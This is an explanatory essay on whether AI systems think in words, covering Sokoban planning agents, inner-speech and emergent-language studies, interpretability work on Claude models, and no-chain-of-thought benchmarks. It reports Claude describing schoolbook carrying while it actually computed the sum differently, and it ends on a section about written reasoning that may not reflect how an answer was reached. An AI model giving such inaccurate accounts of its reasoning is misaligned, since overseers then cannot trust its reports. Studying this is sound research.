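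Reward training still needs some successes to learn from. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports artificial experiments in which reward training helped only models that already produced a few complete solutions. Models that knew the individual steps but could not combine them improved after seeing demonstrations of how to do so, and reward training then brought large gains.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found signs of the same limit in five models. Ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then tried a three-round procedure. In each round, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and went back to reward training. The share rose by 9.8 points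 over the base models, because copying the teacher gave the models the examples that reward training needed to build on.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In its account, reward can help create an ability, but only when combined with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, interaction or new information.

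### OpenAI's figure for GPT-4

If models learn to reason in writing mostly from their original training on text, they should get better at it as they get better at predicting text. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures relevant to this prediction in a post that the Free Press Journal attributes to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The figures are for log-perplexity, a model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop the ability further and build its reasoning models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of $e^{-0.99}$, or 37 per cent, and GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent. A small improvement on each token can make a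 large difference over a long chain of reasoning.

Pachocki favours the view that reward brings out existing abilities. He says the first stage of training creates a model's capabilities and later stages elicit them. He also notes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity, so log-perplexity does not capture whatever reward training contributes.

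There is little reason to treat 0.91 as a threshold. Two models are too few to show where an ability begins, and Pachocki reports no experiment that varies prediction error while holding everything else constant. OpenAI measured these figures on its own private code, so other developers can't compare their models against them. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Wei and Kojima had both found that written reasoning improved models' answers. At most, the figure marks the point at which OpenAI found the ability good enough to build on.

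### What emerged

Language models copied the form of their reasoning from people. They used human phrases to second-guess themselves before any reward training, and training Llama on more human-written mathematics made it better at learning from reward. But copying does not explain the improvement that came from reward itself. Rewarding correct answers raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with no further demonstrations, and it favoured the habits that worked. Reasoning in words is therefore emergent in the sense that reward selects a habit the model already has.

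The rewriting experiment goes further, since the network invented combined steps it had never seen, without training on any English. But its training text consisted of written steps from the start, so it did not discover for itself that writing down intermediate steps is useful. None of these experiments shows a system learning to reason in something like words without examples of step-by-step writing.

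## Does verbal thinking arise in systems not trained on human text?

Agents that learn a game from reward alone are a stricter test than language models, because they have no human writing to copy. Some of them have learned to plan, but their plans look more like arrows on a map than sentences. Researchers have also built systems that talk to themselves, but they usually supplied the words, the habit of self-talk, or both. The closest to an exception is a small 2005 simulation in which artificial organisms repeated to themselves a signal that their own population had invented.

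### Learning to plan from reward alone

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The networks earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. They lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Nobody showed them solutions or gave them a model for predicting the results of their moves.

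Their best design has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Before every move, the network updates each square three times, mainly from its own numbers and those of its neighbours. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an earlier calculation.

After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. Three designs whose structure imitated a planning method solved between 56 and 84 per cent. A high score doesn't prove that an agent plans, because a large network of a type designed for image recognition reached 96 per cent.

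Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. Its results on harder levels improved by about 5 per cent. The board did not change during the wait, so the improvement must have come from the extra computation. A network whose memory was not laid out as a grid gained nothing from waiting.

The agent sometimes gives itself extra time to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that it can delay an irreversible move by going round in a cycle, and that its plans change 60 per cent faster during these cycles than at other times. The agent loses 0.01 points a step, so a short delay loses it very little compared with the 10 points it gets for finishing. It cannot skip or add to the three updates before each move, so they are not thought actions. Going round in a cycle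 comes closer to one, although it briefly changes the agent's position.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of this design. For each square of an eight-by-eight board, they wanted to know from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. They could find the right answers by letting the agent finish the level.

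They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. For each square, a probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored in memory for that square. The probe could not have worked out a route from so few numbers, so the information must already have been in the memory. Similar probes given the raw board did far worse.

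The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers gave the agent 15 more rounds of updates by making it stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

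These readings might still have been a by-product that played no part in the agent's choices. To check, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In half of the levels they changed the agent's own route, and in the other half the route along which it would push a box. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

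| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns of similar strength also diverted the agent fairly often, so simple disruption may account for part of the effect, but it cannot account for most of it, especially in the third layer. After the edits, the probes usually read out a new plan along the long route, and the agent carried it out.

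*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further and largely reverse-engineers how the network represents and extends its plan, so the evidence for planning in this agent is unusually strong. It is less clear how far this finding generalises. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

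### Arrows on a map

The plans share some features with language. A label means much the same thing wherever it appears, since the pattern for "never" worked on whichever squares the researchers chose. The labels also combine into new plans. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels with more boxes and targets than it met in training, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared partway through.

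But the agent's labels sit side by side rather than in sequence like the parts of a sentence, and the network can revise all of them at once. Each label's position in the memory shows which square it refers to, like an arrow's position on a map. The labels also express very little. They can represent a box moving left, but not a condition, such as moving it left only if the other box is stuck.

It is also uncertain whether the network itself uses five separate symbols. The researchers had defined five answers, so the probes could only output one of those five, whatever the underlying numbers were like.

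The structure of the memory probably explains much of this. A network that stores numbers for every square can easily hold a map there, and updating a whole map in parallel is quicker than describing it one symbol at a time. The result suggests that a learner adopts a format that suits its task and architecture, and that for a board game this format need not resemble words.

### Inner voices that designers built in

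Other researchers have given a system inner speech and measured whether it helps. *AI learns better when it talks to itself*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes one such study by Jeffrey Queißer and Jun Tani, published in *Neural Computation* in December 2025. The system had to regenerate patterns or reverse their order. It received each pattern as a sequence over time, followed by a goal in language, according to The Brighter Side's *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans*.

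The researchers first varied the system's working memory. Versions with several slots, each a temporary store for one piece of information, applied what they had learned to new cases better than simpler versions. The researchers then added what they call self-mumbling targets, which required the system to talk to itself a set number of times. Performance improved again, mostly when the system had to juggle several tasks or complete one with many steps. OIST gives no figures for these gains but says the method works with sparse data.

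The designers supplied the memory slots, the goals and the mumbling. Queißer says they structured the training data in a way that "teaches our system to talk to itself". The study is evidence that self-talk can help a system learn from limited data, but the system had no opportunity to develop the habit on its own.

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) supplied the thoughts their agent learned from. The agent explores a simulated grid of nine rooms, sees only the seven-by-seven patch in front of it, and receives English instructions to find objects or open doors. The environment comes with a hand-written program that solves these tasks. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to turn the program's internal states into English thoughts, such as "open red door to explore", and paired them with the program's actions in a million demonstrations.

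One part of the network learned to produce the thoughts, and another learned to choose actions based on them. This agent learned faster than one that copied only the actions, and it reached a higher success rate. Its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like those in training. In one case, a purple ball blocked the agent's way to a purple box. The agent produced a new thought about removing the ball, moved the ball aside and returned to its original goal.

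Hu and Clune also trained almost the same network without example thoughts. Its thought-producing part could still pass a vector to its action-choosing part, but the network did substantially worse. Being able to pass this vector was evidently not enough for the agent to develop equally useful thoughts, at least when it learned only by copying actions.

The comparison doesn't show that English was responsible, because the example thoughts also gave the network the solver's aim at every step, which the actions alone do not reveal. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replace each English thought with an arbitrary code number that carries the same information. If the agent did as well with the numbers, the words themselves would matter little.

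Some designers have built inner speech directly into a robot's control system. Communications of the ACM reports that Antonio Chella and Arianna Pipitone did this in 2021 with a robot called Pepper. When they asked it to put a napkin in the wrong place, it reasoned aloud in ordinary language about the conflict with its table-setting rules, then complied.

### Codes that agents invent

Agents that have to communicate can develop a language of their own. *Language Re-Entrance and the 'Inner Voice'* (Steels, 2003) describes simulated agents and robots that try to refer to objects or events in front of them. An agent that lacks a word makes one up. Each agent tracks how often each word has worked for a given meaning and prefers the most successful one. Successful words get used more, which makes them more successful, until a single word dominates for each meaning. This happened even in a population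 that grew to 1,500 agents.

Grammar was much harder to produce. An agent with words but no grammar might say the equivalent of "push red block green block", which is ambiguous if the listener has seen each block push the other. Steels made progress by having speakers run their own sentences through the system they used to understand others. A speaker that found two readings could add a marker to show which block did the pushing. The listener could work out what the marker meant by analysing why it had failed to understand. Populations of these agents came to share a set of these markers, much like Latin case endings.

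The agents have a kind of inner voice, since their own words return to them as input. But Steels supplied the parser, the loop and the rules for repairing an ambiguous sentence, and the agents used them to check what they said to others. Steels suggests that people could later have used the same loop to rehearse a conversation or criticise their own ideas. *A self-regulation model of inner speech* (2007) argues that checking grammar is too small a role for inner speech, because inner speech structures a person's activity more broadly.

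According to Mirolli and Parisi in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, other simulations have produced compositional codes, in which parts of a signal stand for parts of its meaning. They point out that most models ensure communication will emerge, for example by rewarding agents directly for understanding one another. Researchers also tend to plan the stages through which agents learn a code. *How Intrinsic Motivation can Speed Up Language Emergence* investigates how to remove this help by letting agents set their own challenges. Invented codes can therefore have some of the structure of language, but usually with a lot of help from researchers.

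### A signal repeated to oneself

In 2005, Mirolli and Parisi simulated organisms that used an invented signal privately. Each organism starts at one end of an eleven-cell corridor with a mushroom at the other end. Half the mushrooms are edible and half are poisonous, and the organism can't see which until it is one cell away. It gains 30 points for eating an edible mushroom, loses 5 for eating a poisonous one, and loses 1 for every step.

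The best possible score over a lifetime of 420 mushrooms is 4,200. An organism that walks up to inspect every mushroom wastes nine steps on each of the 210 poisonous ones and scores 2,310, or 55 per cent of the maximum. It can do better if another organism, standing beside the mushroom, sends it a reliable signal. The signal is a pair of numbers that has no meaning at the start.

Small networks controlled the organisms and evolved over a thousand generations. At first, signaling kept breaking down because good signals helped the listener but not the sender, so organisms that sent misleading signals did just as well or better.

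In another version, the sender signalled once and left. The listener's network had no memory, but it received its own outgoing signal as input at the next step, so the listener could remember the message by repeating it all the way down the corridor. An organism that produced bad signals now misled itself as well as others. Average scores fluctuated between 78 and 95 per cent of the maximum, compared with 50 to 80 per cent before, and the signals became clearer and more stable.

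No human language went into this simulation, and the organisms used their own code as a reminder. But this is a very small step towards verbal thinking, because the signal has only two meanings, has no parts to recombine, and is used to remember a message rather than to work anything out. Mirolli and Parisi also connected the organism's output to its input and gave it no other way to remember. With an ordinary memory, it might never have needed to signal to itself.

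Reinforcement learning has produced similar private notes. Hanna and Corrado mention a 2001 system by Peshkin and co-authors in which an agent could write to an external memory, whose contents became part of its observations. Again, the designers provided the memory, and the agent had to learn what to write in it.

In *Talking to Oneself as a Selective Pressure for the Emergence of Language*, Mirolli and Parisi tested another use of self-talk. They taught a network to respond differently to four categories of object and gave it a word for each. When the network named an object to itself, aloud or silently, its internal states for the four categories became more distinct, about as much as when it heard the word from someone else. But the researchers had chosen the words, and they measured the network's internal states, not whether it acted more successfully.

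### A direct test

Systems not trained on human text have planned without words, invented words to communicate with other agents, and repeated a signal as a reminder, but none has done all three at once. A convincing demonstration would need an agent that solves a problem by combining symbols it invented, even though it could have used another medium.

Researchers could try this with pairs of agents in mazes whose locked doors need keys of matching colours. One agent, the guide, sees the whole maze, and the other, the walker, sees only the squares around it. The guide can send strings made from twenty initially meaningless symbols, and both agents earn a reward when the walker gets out. The agents take turns in each role. This stage would connect the symbols with useful behaviour. Without such a connection, an agent has little reason to produce them, as Hanna and Corrado found with the agent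 that started from scratch on their grid.

Each agent would then face new mazes alone, seeing the whole maze briefly at the start and then finding its way out from memory. It could still output symbols and read them back at the next step, but it would get no reward for doing so and no one would show it how. It would also have an ordinary memory made of continuous numbers, so it would not have to rely on symbols. The researchers could vary the size of that memory and compare these agents with others that had never communicated, and with a group that could send itself vectors instead of symbols.

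If an agent began to talk to itself, the researchers could replace its symbol for the red key with the one for the blue key and see whether it went to the wrong key. They could also keep certain combinations, such as a blue key followed by a red door, out of the communication stage and check whether the agent produced them when it needed them. Finally, they could train the agent further with a small penalty for each symbol and see whether it kept talking to itself.

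Words would look like a fallback if agents talked to themselves only when their other memory was very small. If agents with plenty of other memory still talked to themselves, and solved more mazes as a result, the symbols would be useful for more than making up for a lack of memory.

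## What reasoning do language models do without writing it down?

The agents that learned Sokoban planned in something like arrows on a map. Some of a language model's unwritten reasoning is more verbal, as one might expect from a system that learned from text. Anthropic's researchers have found hidden states that correspond to particular words, and changing those states changes what the model concludes. But other calculations in the same models look nothing like sentences. Models can also do much more without writing than they could a year ago, which weakens one of the main reasons for them to think in words.

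### How researchers trace a hidden step

The individual numbers in a network are hard to interpret because each one is usually used in many unrelated calculations. To get around this, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The copy replaces part of each layer with units called features, 30 million in all. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a rhyming sound. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

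They then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, which gives a graph of steps leading from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, first applied this to a simpler 18-layer model.

The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

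Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from among the successes. The method also can't explain why the model reads from some earlier tokens and not others, because it takes that as given. Their examples show that a model can reason in these ways, but not how often it does.

### From Dallas to Austin

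Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph showed both a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento", though Dallas was still in the prompt. When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, the model named other state capitals.

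This is the same kind of chain as France to Paris to the climate of Paris, except that the model never wrote down the middle term. A forward pass can therefore connect two facts by itself, at least when the model knows both well.

The model also chose some of its words well before writing them. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they also replaced the planned final word with "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the new word 70 per cent of the time.

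Researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features they identified may miss some of its plans. A plan for a rhyme also has to involve words, so this result doesn't show whether the model uses words to plan on other tasks.

### Adding without carrying

Arithmetic is a better test of whether unwritten reasoning has to be verbal, because a person could do it in words. Most people who add 36 and 59 in their heads add the 6 and the 9, carry 1, and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead got the right answer by using two methods at once.

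One route approximated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and produced features for a sum near 92. The other ignored the tens and looked up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together, the two routes gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues think that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. In its unwritten reasoning, the model computed a rough magnitude and a final digit in parallel, which is not much like silently reciting the schoolbook method.

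### Rules that work on different inputs

Lindsey and colleagues also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. These represented smallness, opposites and largeness, while other features represented which language to answer in.

The researchers could change each part separately:

| What they changed | Result |
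|---|---|
| The relation, from "opposite" to "synonym" | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| The word, from "small" to "hot" | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language | the opposite of "small" in a different language |

The replacement features for the relation and the word came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected a language of thought to apply one rule to different contents in this way.

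The model also reused its addition features. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The citation gave volume 36, and the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. In another example, the model completed (4 + 5) × 3 with 27, using 9 as an intermediate result without writing it.

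These rules are only partly like the symbols in a computer program, which either match or don't. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength. Only 10 of the 27 multilingual features mattered enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three languages. The evidence also comes from a few simple relations in one model, so it doesn't show that the model can apply any rule to any content.

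It is still good evidence that some of the model's concepts are shared across languages. Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations and found that the features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

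Researchers disagree about whether models think in English. Schut and colleagues found that models favour English representations, while Wendler and colleagues found shared representations that are closest to English. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude 3.5 Haiku has multilingual concepts, with English as the default for expressing them. For example, a feature for largeness has a stronger direct connection to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages.

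### Reading words that the model does not say

In 2026, Wes Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic looked for verbal thoughts more directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool was the Jacobian lens, which returned "halfway" and "done" while Claude counted to five.

To build it, the researchers calculate how a small change to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, alters the final layer's hidden state at the same token and at later tokens $t'$. They then average this effect over many positions and texts:

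$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The lens multiplies a hidden state by the matrix $J_\ell$, rescales the result and applies the model's usual final step to score every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading.

The average is meant to separate what a state means from how the model uses it in a particular text. In the question about Dallas, a state that represents Texas mainly leads the model to say "Austin". Over many unrelated texts, the same state would presumably lead to "Texas" more often than to any particular city.

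Each token has its own direction in the space of hidden states. J-space is the researchers' name for the states that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden state accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

They then tested whether these states affect the model's answers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, swapping directions put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

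This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's words. They therefore built a representation of each concept another way, from the model's state when asked to talk about that concept. Only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in these representations was inside the J-space. When the researchers swapped just that part, the new word reached the top five 59 per cent of the time. When they swapped the rest, scaled to the same strength, the new word reached the top five only 5 per cent of the time. Even that effect vanished when they stopped the rest from altering the J-space in later layers.

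These experiments concern what the model can report, not how it reasons. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the lens showed the rest of "crookedly", which the model had to write next.

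In the same study, researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding states mostly reversed the improvement. What the model would have said if interrupted apparently affected what it did, which is difficult to explain if the word-like states serve only for speaking.

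### When the words are missing

The model doesn't put all the information it uses into word-like form. In one experiment, Claude read the same passage, which called for an adjective next, for two different tasks. When it had to predict the next word, it chose a suitable adjective, but the lens did not return "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When it had to name that word's part of speech, the lens did return "adjective" while Claude was reading. The model used the grammatical category in both tasks, but represented it as a word only when it had to name it.

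Much of a model's skill with language, like much of a person's, seems to work without internal commentary. A fluent speaker can use adjectives correctly without thinking "adjective". Fernyhough and Borghi similarly suggest that inner speech helps mainly when something is hard to name.

The J-space also differs from inner speech as people report it. It holds a changing set of words, with no grammar to show how they relate, so it cannot by itself distinguish "Susan loves John" from "John loves Susan". The model may store those relations elsewhere.

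The lens can return only vocabulary entries, so it is also unclear how verbal the underlying states are. Lindsey and colleagues' results also suggest that if a concept is shared between languages but connects most strongly to English words, a tool that measures connections to words will tend to return an English one. "Large" would then be the lens's English label for a concept that the model does not represent in English.

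### What "workspace" means

Global workspace theory proposes that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and that a small amount of information at a time becomes conscious by entering a shared workspace that all of these processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this by contrasting posture, which the brain adjusts without our noticing, with a plan for a shopping trip, which we can describe and think over.

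Gurnee and co-authors argue that the J-space does a similar job. The model can report what is in it, change it on request and use it in a variety of tasks. The J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents, and it connects with the rest of the network more widely than other representations do. A shared format would be useful to a network because one part could write a result once and many others could read it.

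The researchers do not claim that the model works like a brain. In the theory, information circulates between the workspace and the specialised processes, whereas the J-space operates within a single forward pass. A transformer also has no obviously separate processes for a workspace to connect. The researchers do not know whether concepts compete for a place in the J-space as sharply as they are thought to compete for the workspace in people.

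Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its report, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. They helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) says that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Their commentary is therefore informed, but not fully independent of the report.

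Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an openly available model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and co-authors take no position on this either, though readers may take the word "workspace" to imply that Claude is conscious.

The study also partly answers whether models think in words. Although nobody designed the J-space or rewarded the model for having one, some of the model's intermediate results take a form closely connected to words, and the more demanding kinds of unwritten reasoning get worse without it. But this model learned by predicting text and must turn its results into tokens, so its training strongly favors a form that is easy to put into words. Training would not favor such a form in a network that controlled a robot arm.

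### How much fits without a chain of thought

*Think Fast* (2026) measures how much a model can do when it must answer without a chain of thought. The researchers collected tests that included arithmetic, chess puzzles, crosswords and competition mathematics, and estimated how long each problem takes a person. They used these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that the model gets right 50% of the time.

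For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the horizon was 3 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* later ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. Of these, 31 required a single-token answer. The other six allowed longer answers, such as computer programs, which let a model do some reasoning as it writes.

| Test, without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
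|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes on the lookup test even when the chain had ten links, eight more than in the question about Dallas. It was still poor at filling in number grids, where each entry limits the others and a solver often has to track several possibilities.

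Astra did so well on ten of the benchmarks that its time horizon is hard to calculate. The method fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $s$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the 31 single-token benchmarks, the best fit has $h$ at 2.5 hours and $s$ at only 0.276. With these values, Astra would still succeed on 42 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours, compared with 56 per cent of those that take one hour. The curve is so flat that a small change in the data moves the halfway point a long way.

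To make up for the lack of long tasks, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every such task, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. This seems safer, because the assumption greatly affects the estimate. In the researchers' checks, replacing ten imaginary benchmarks of problems lasting two hours or more with one of two-hour problems raises the typical estimate from 21 minutes to 1.1 hours.

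With a stricter standard, the estimate depends less on whether the imaginary benchmarks are included. Astra succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that are about 1 minute long without those benchmarks and 1.5 minutes long with them. It can sometimes do long tasks without writing out its reasoning, but it is reliable only on short ones.

The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of the reasoning it requires. A person may need several minutes to multiply large numbers or look up a fact that a model has memorised. A network may therefore need few steps for a task that takes a person twenty minutes, and many for a puzzle that takes one minute.

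### Extra room without extra words

The same researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to some of Astra's prompts. With 500 numbers, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, even though the numbers contained nothing about the problem. The model generated no hidden reasoning tokens in any of these runs.

The numbers let the network do more computation in parallel, because it processes each one through all its layers and can use the results when processing later tokens. But the numbers are fixed in advance, so the model cannot use them to carry out a longer series of steps by writing down a result and starting again from the first layer, as it can with a chain of thought.

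The benefit depended on the task. Five hundred numbers added about 4 points on the science questions, where the model probably either knows the relevant facts or doesn't. On one test of strategic reasoning, even ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points. Placeholder tokens had not helped Llama learn Countdown either, so extra tokens help only if the model has a suitable way to use them.

In competition mathematics, at least, a chain of thought may help partly by giving the model more room to compute, regardless of what the words mean. Experiments that compare a chain of thought with an immediate answer can therefore overstate how much the words contribute, unless they also test filler text in place of the reasoning.

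### Why models need to write less

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its models had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business publication Инк, the study found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The study attributed this to the models' greater abilities, their architecture, their training and efforts to save computation. Инк gives no figures for the size of the change.

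Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that a recent change lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before producing each token, which seems to make them more capable. Looped transformers are one way to add this computation. More computation per token should let a model take more reasoning steps before it has to write one down.

Better prediction of text is another likely cause. In its first stage of training, a model has to predict each token in a single forward pass, without writing out any intermediate steps. If an unwritten calculation makes the next token easier to predict, training will favour it. Falling log-perplexity may therefore be a sign that models are doing more reasoning in each pass.

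The published figures have fallen since GPT-4's 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text. Microsoft puts that score in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 40 per cent for GPT-4 to 44 per cent at 0.819 and 47 per cent at 0.76.

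These numbers cannot show how much of the improvement is reasoning. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on a difficult calculation, and that a new model gives the right answer there a probability of 90 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Log-perplexity then falls by

$$0.01\times\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx0.022$$

A model could lower it just as much by learning more facts or matching the style of a text more closely, without any change in its reasoning. Pachocki's mathematical results are also inconclusive, because he does not say that the model produced them without a chain of thought.

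The comparison with GPT-4 may also be unreliable, because OpenAI later changed how it divides text into tokens, and thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. He also notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Since GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, most of the progress between them must have come from later training and written reasoning.

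Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 could test this link. If prediction error determines how much a model can do without writing, the two should have similar time horizons when they answer immediately, even though their time horizons differ greatly when they can reason in text. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Astra is less informative because those models differ in too many other ways.

Developers have a financial reason to use models' new ability to reason without writing out the steps. Инк cites earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes did as well as a more powerful model with a short one, but needed more computation. A company that answers millions of requests may prefer the model that writes less.

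Words are therefore becoming less necessary for problems that a model can solve in one pass, even if some of its hidden states remain word-like. Writing still helps with longer problems. A model that is reliable only on tasks that take a person about a minute has to break an afternoon-long task into parts, and a chain of thought lets it keep the result of each part.

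## Does the answer depend on what the written steps say?

A model that writes out its working and then gives the right answer may not have used the working. It may have reasoned through the words, so that different words would have led to a different answer. The extra tokens may only have let the network do more computation, regardless of their content. Or the model may have settled on its answer before it began to write, and then written steps to fit it.

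Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Many people assume it is faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### Cutting and corrupting the working

The simplest test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's written reasoning averaged four sentences. The researchers cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In a second test, they had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.

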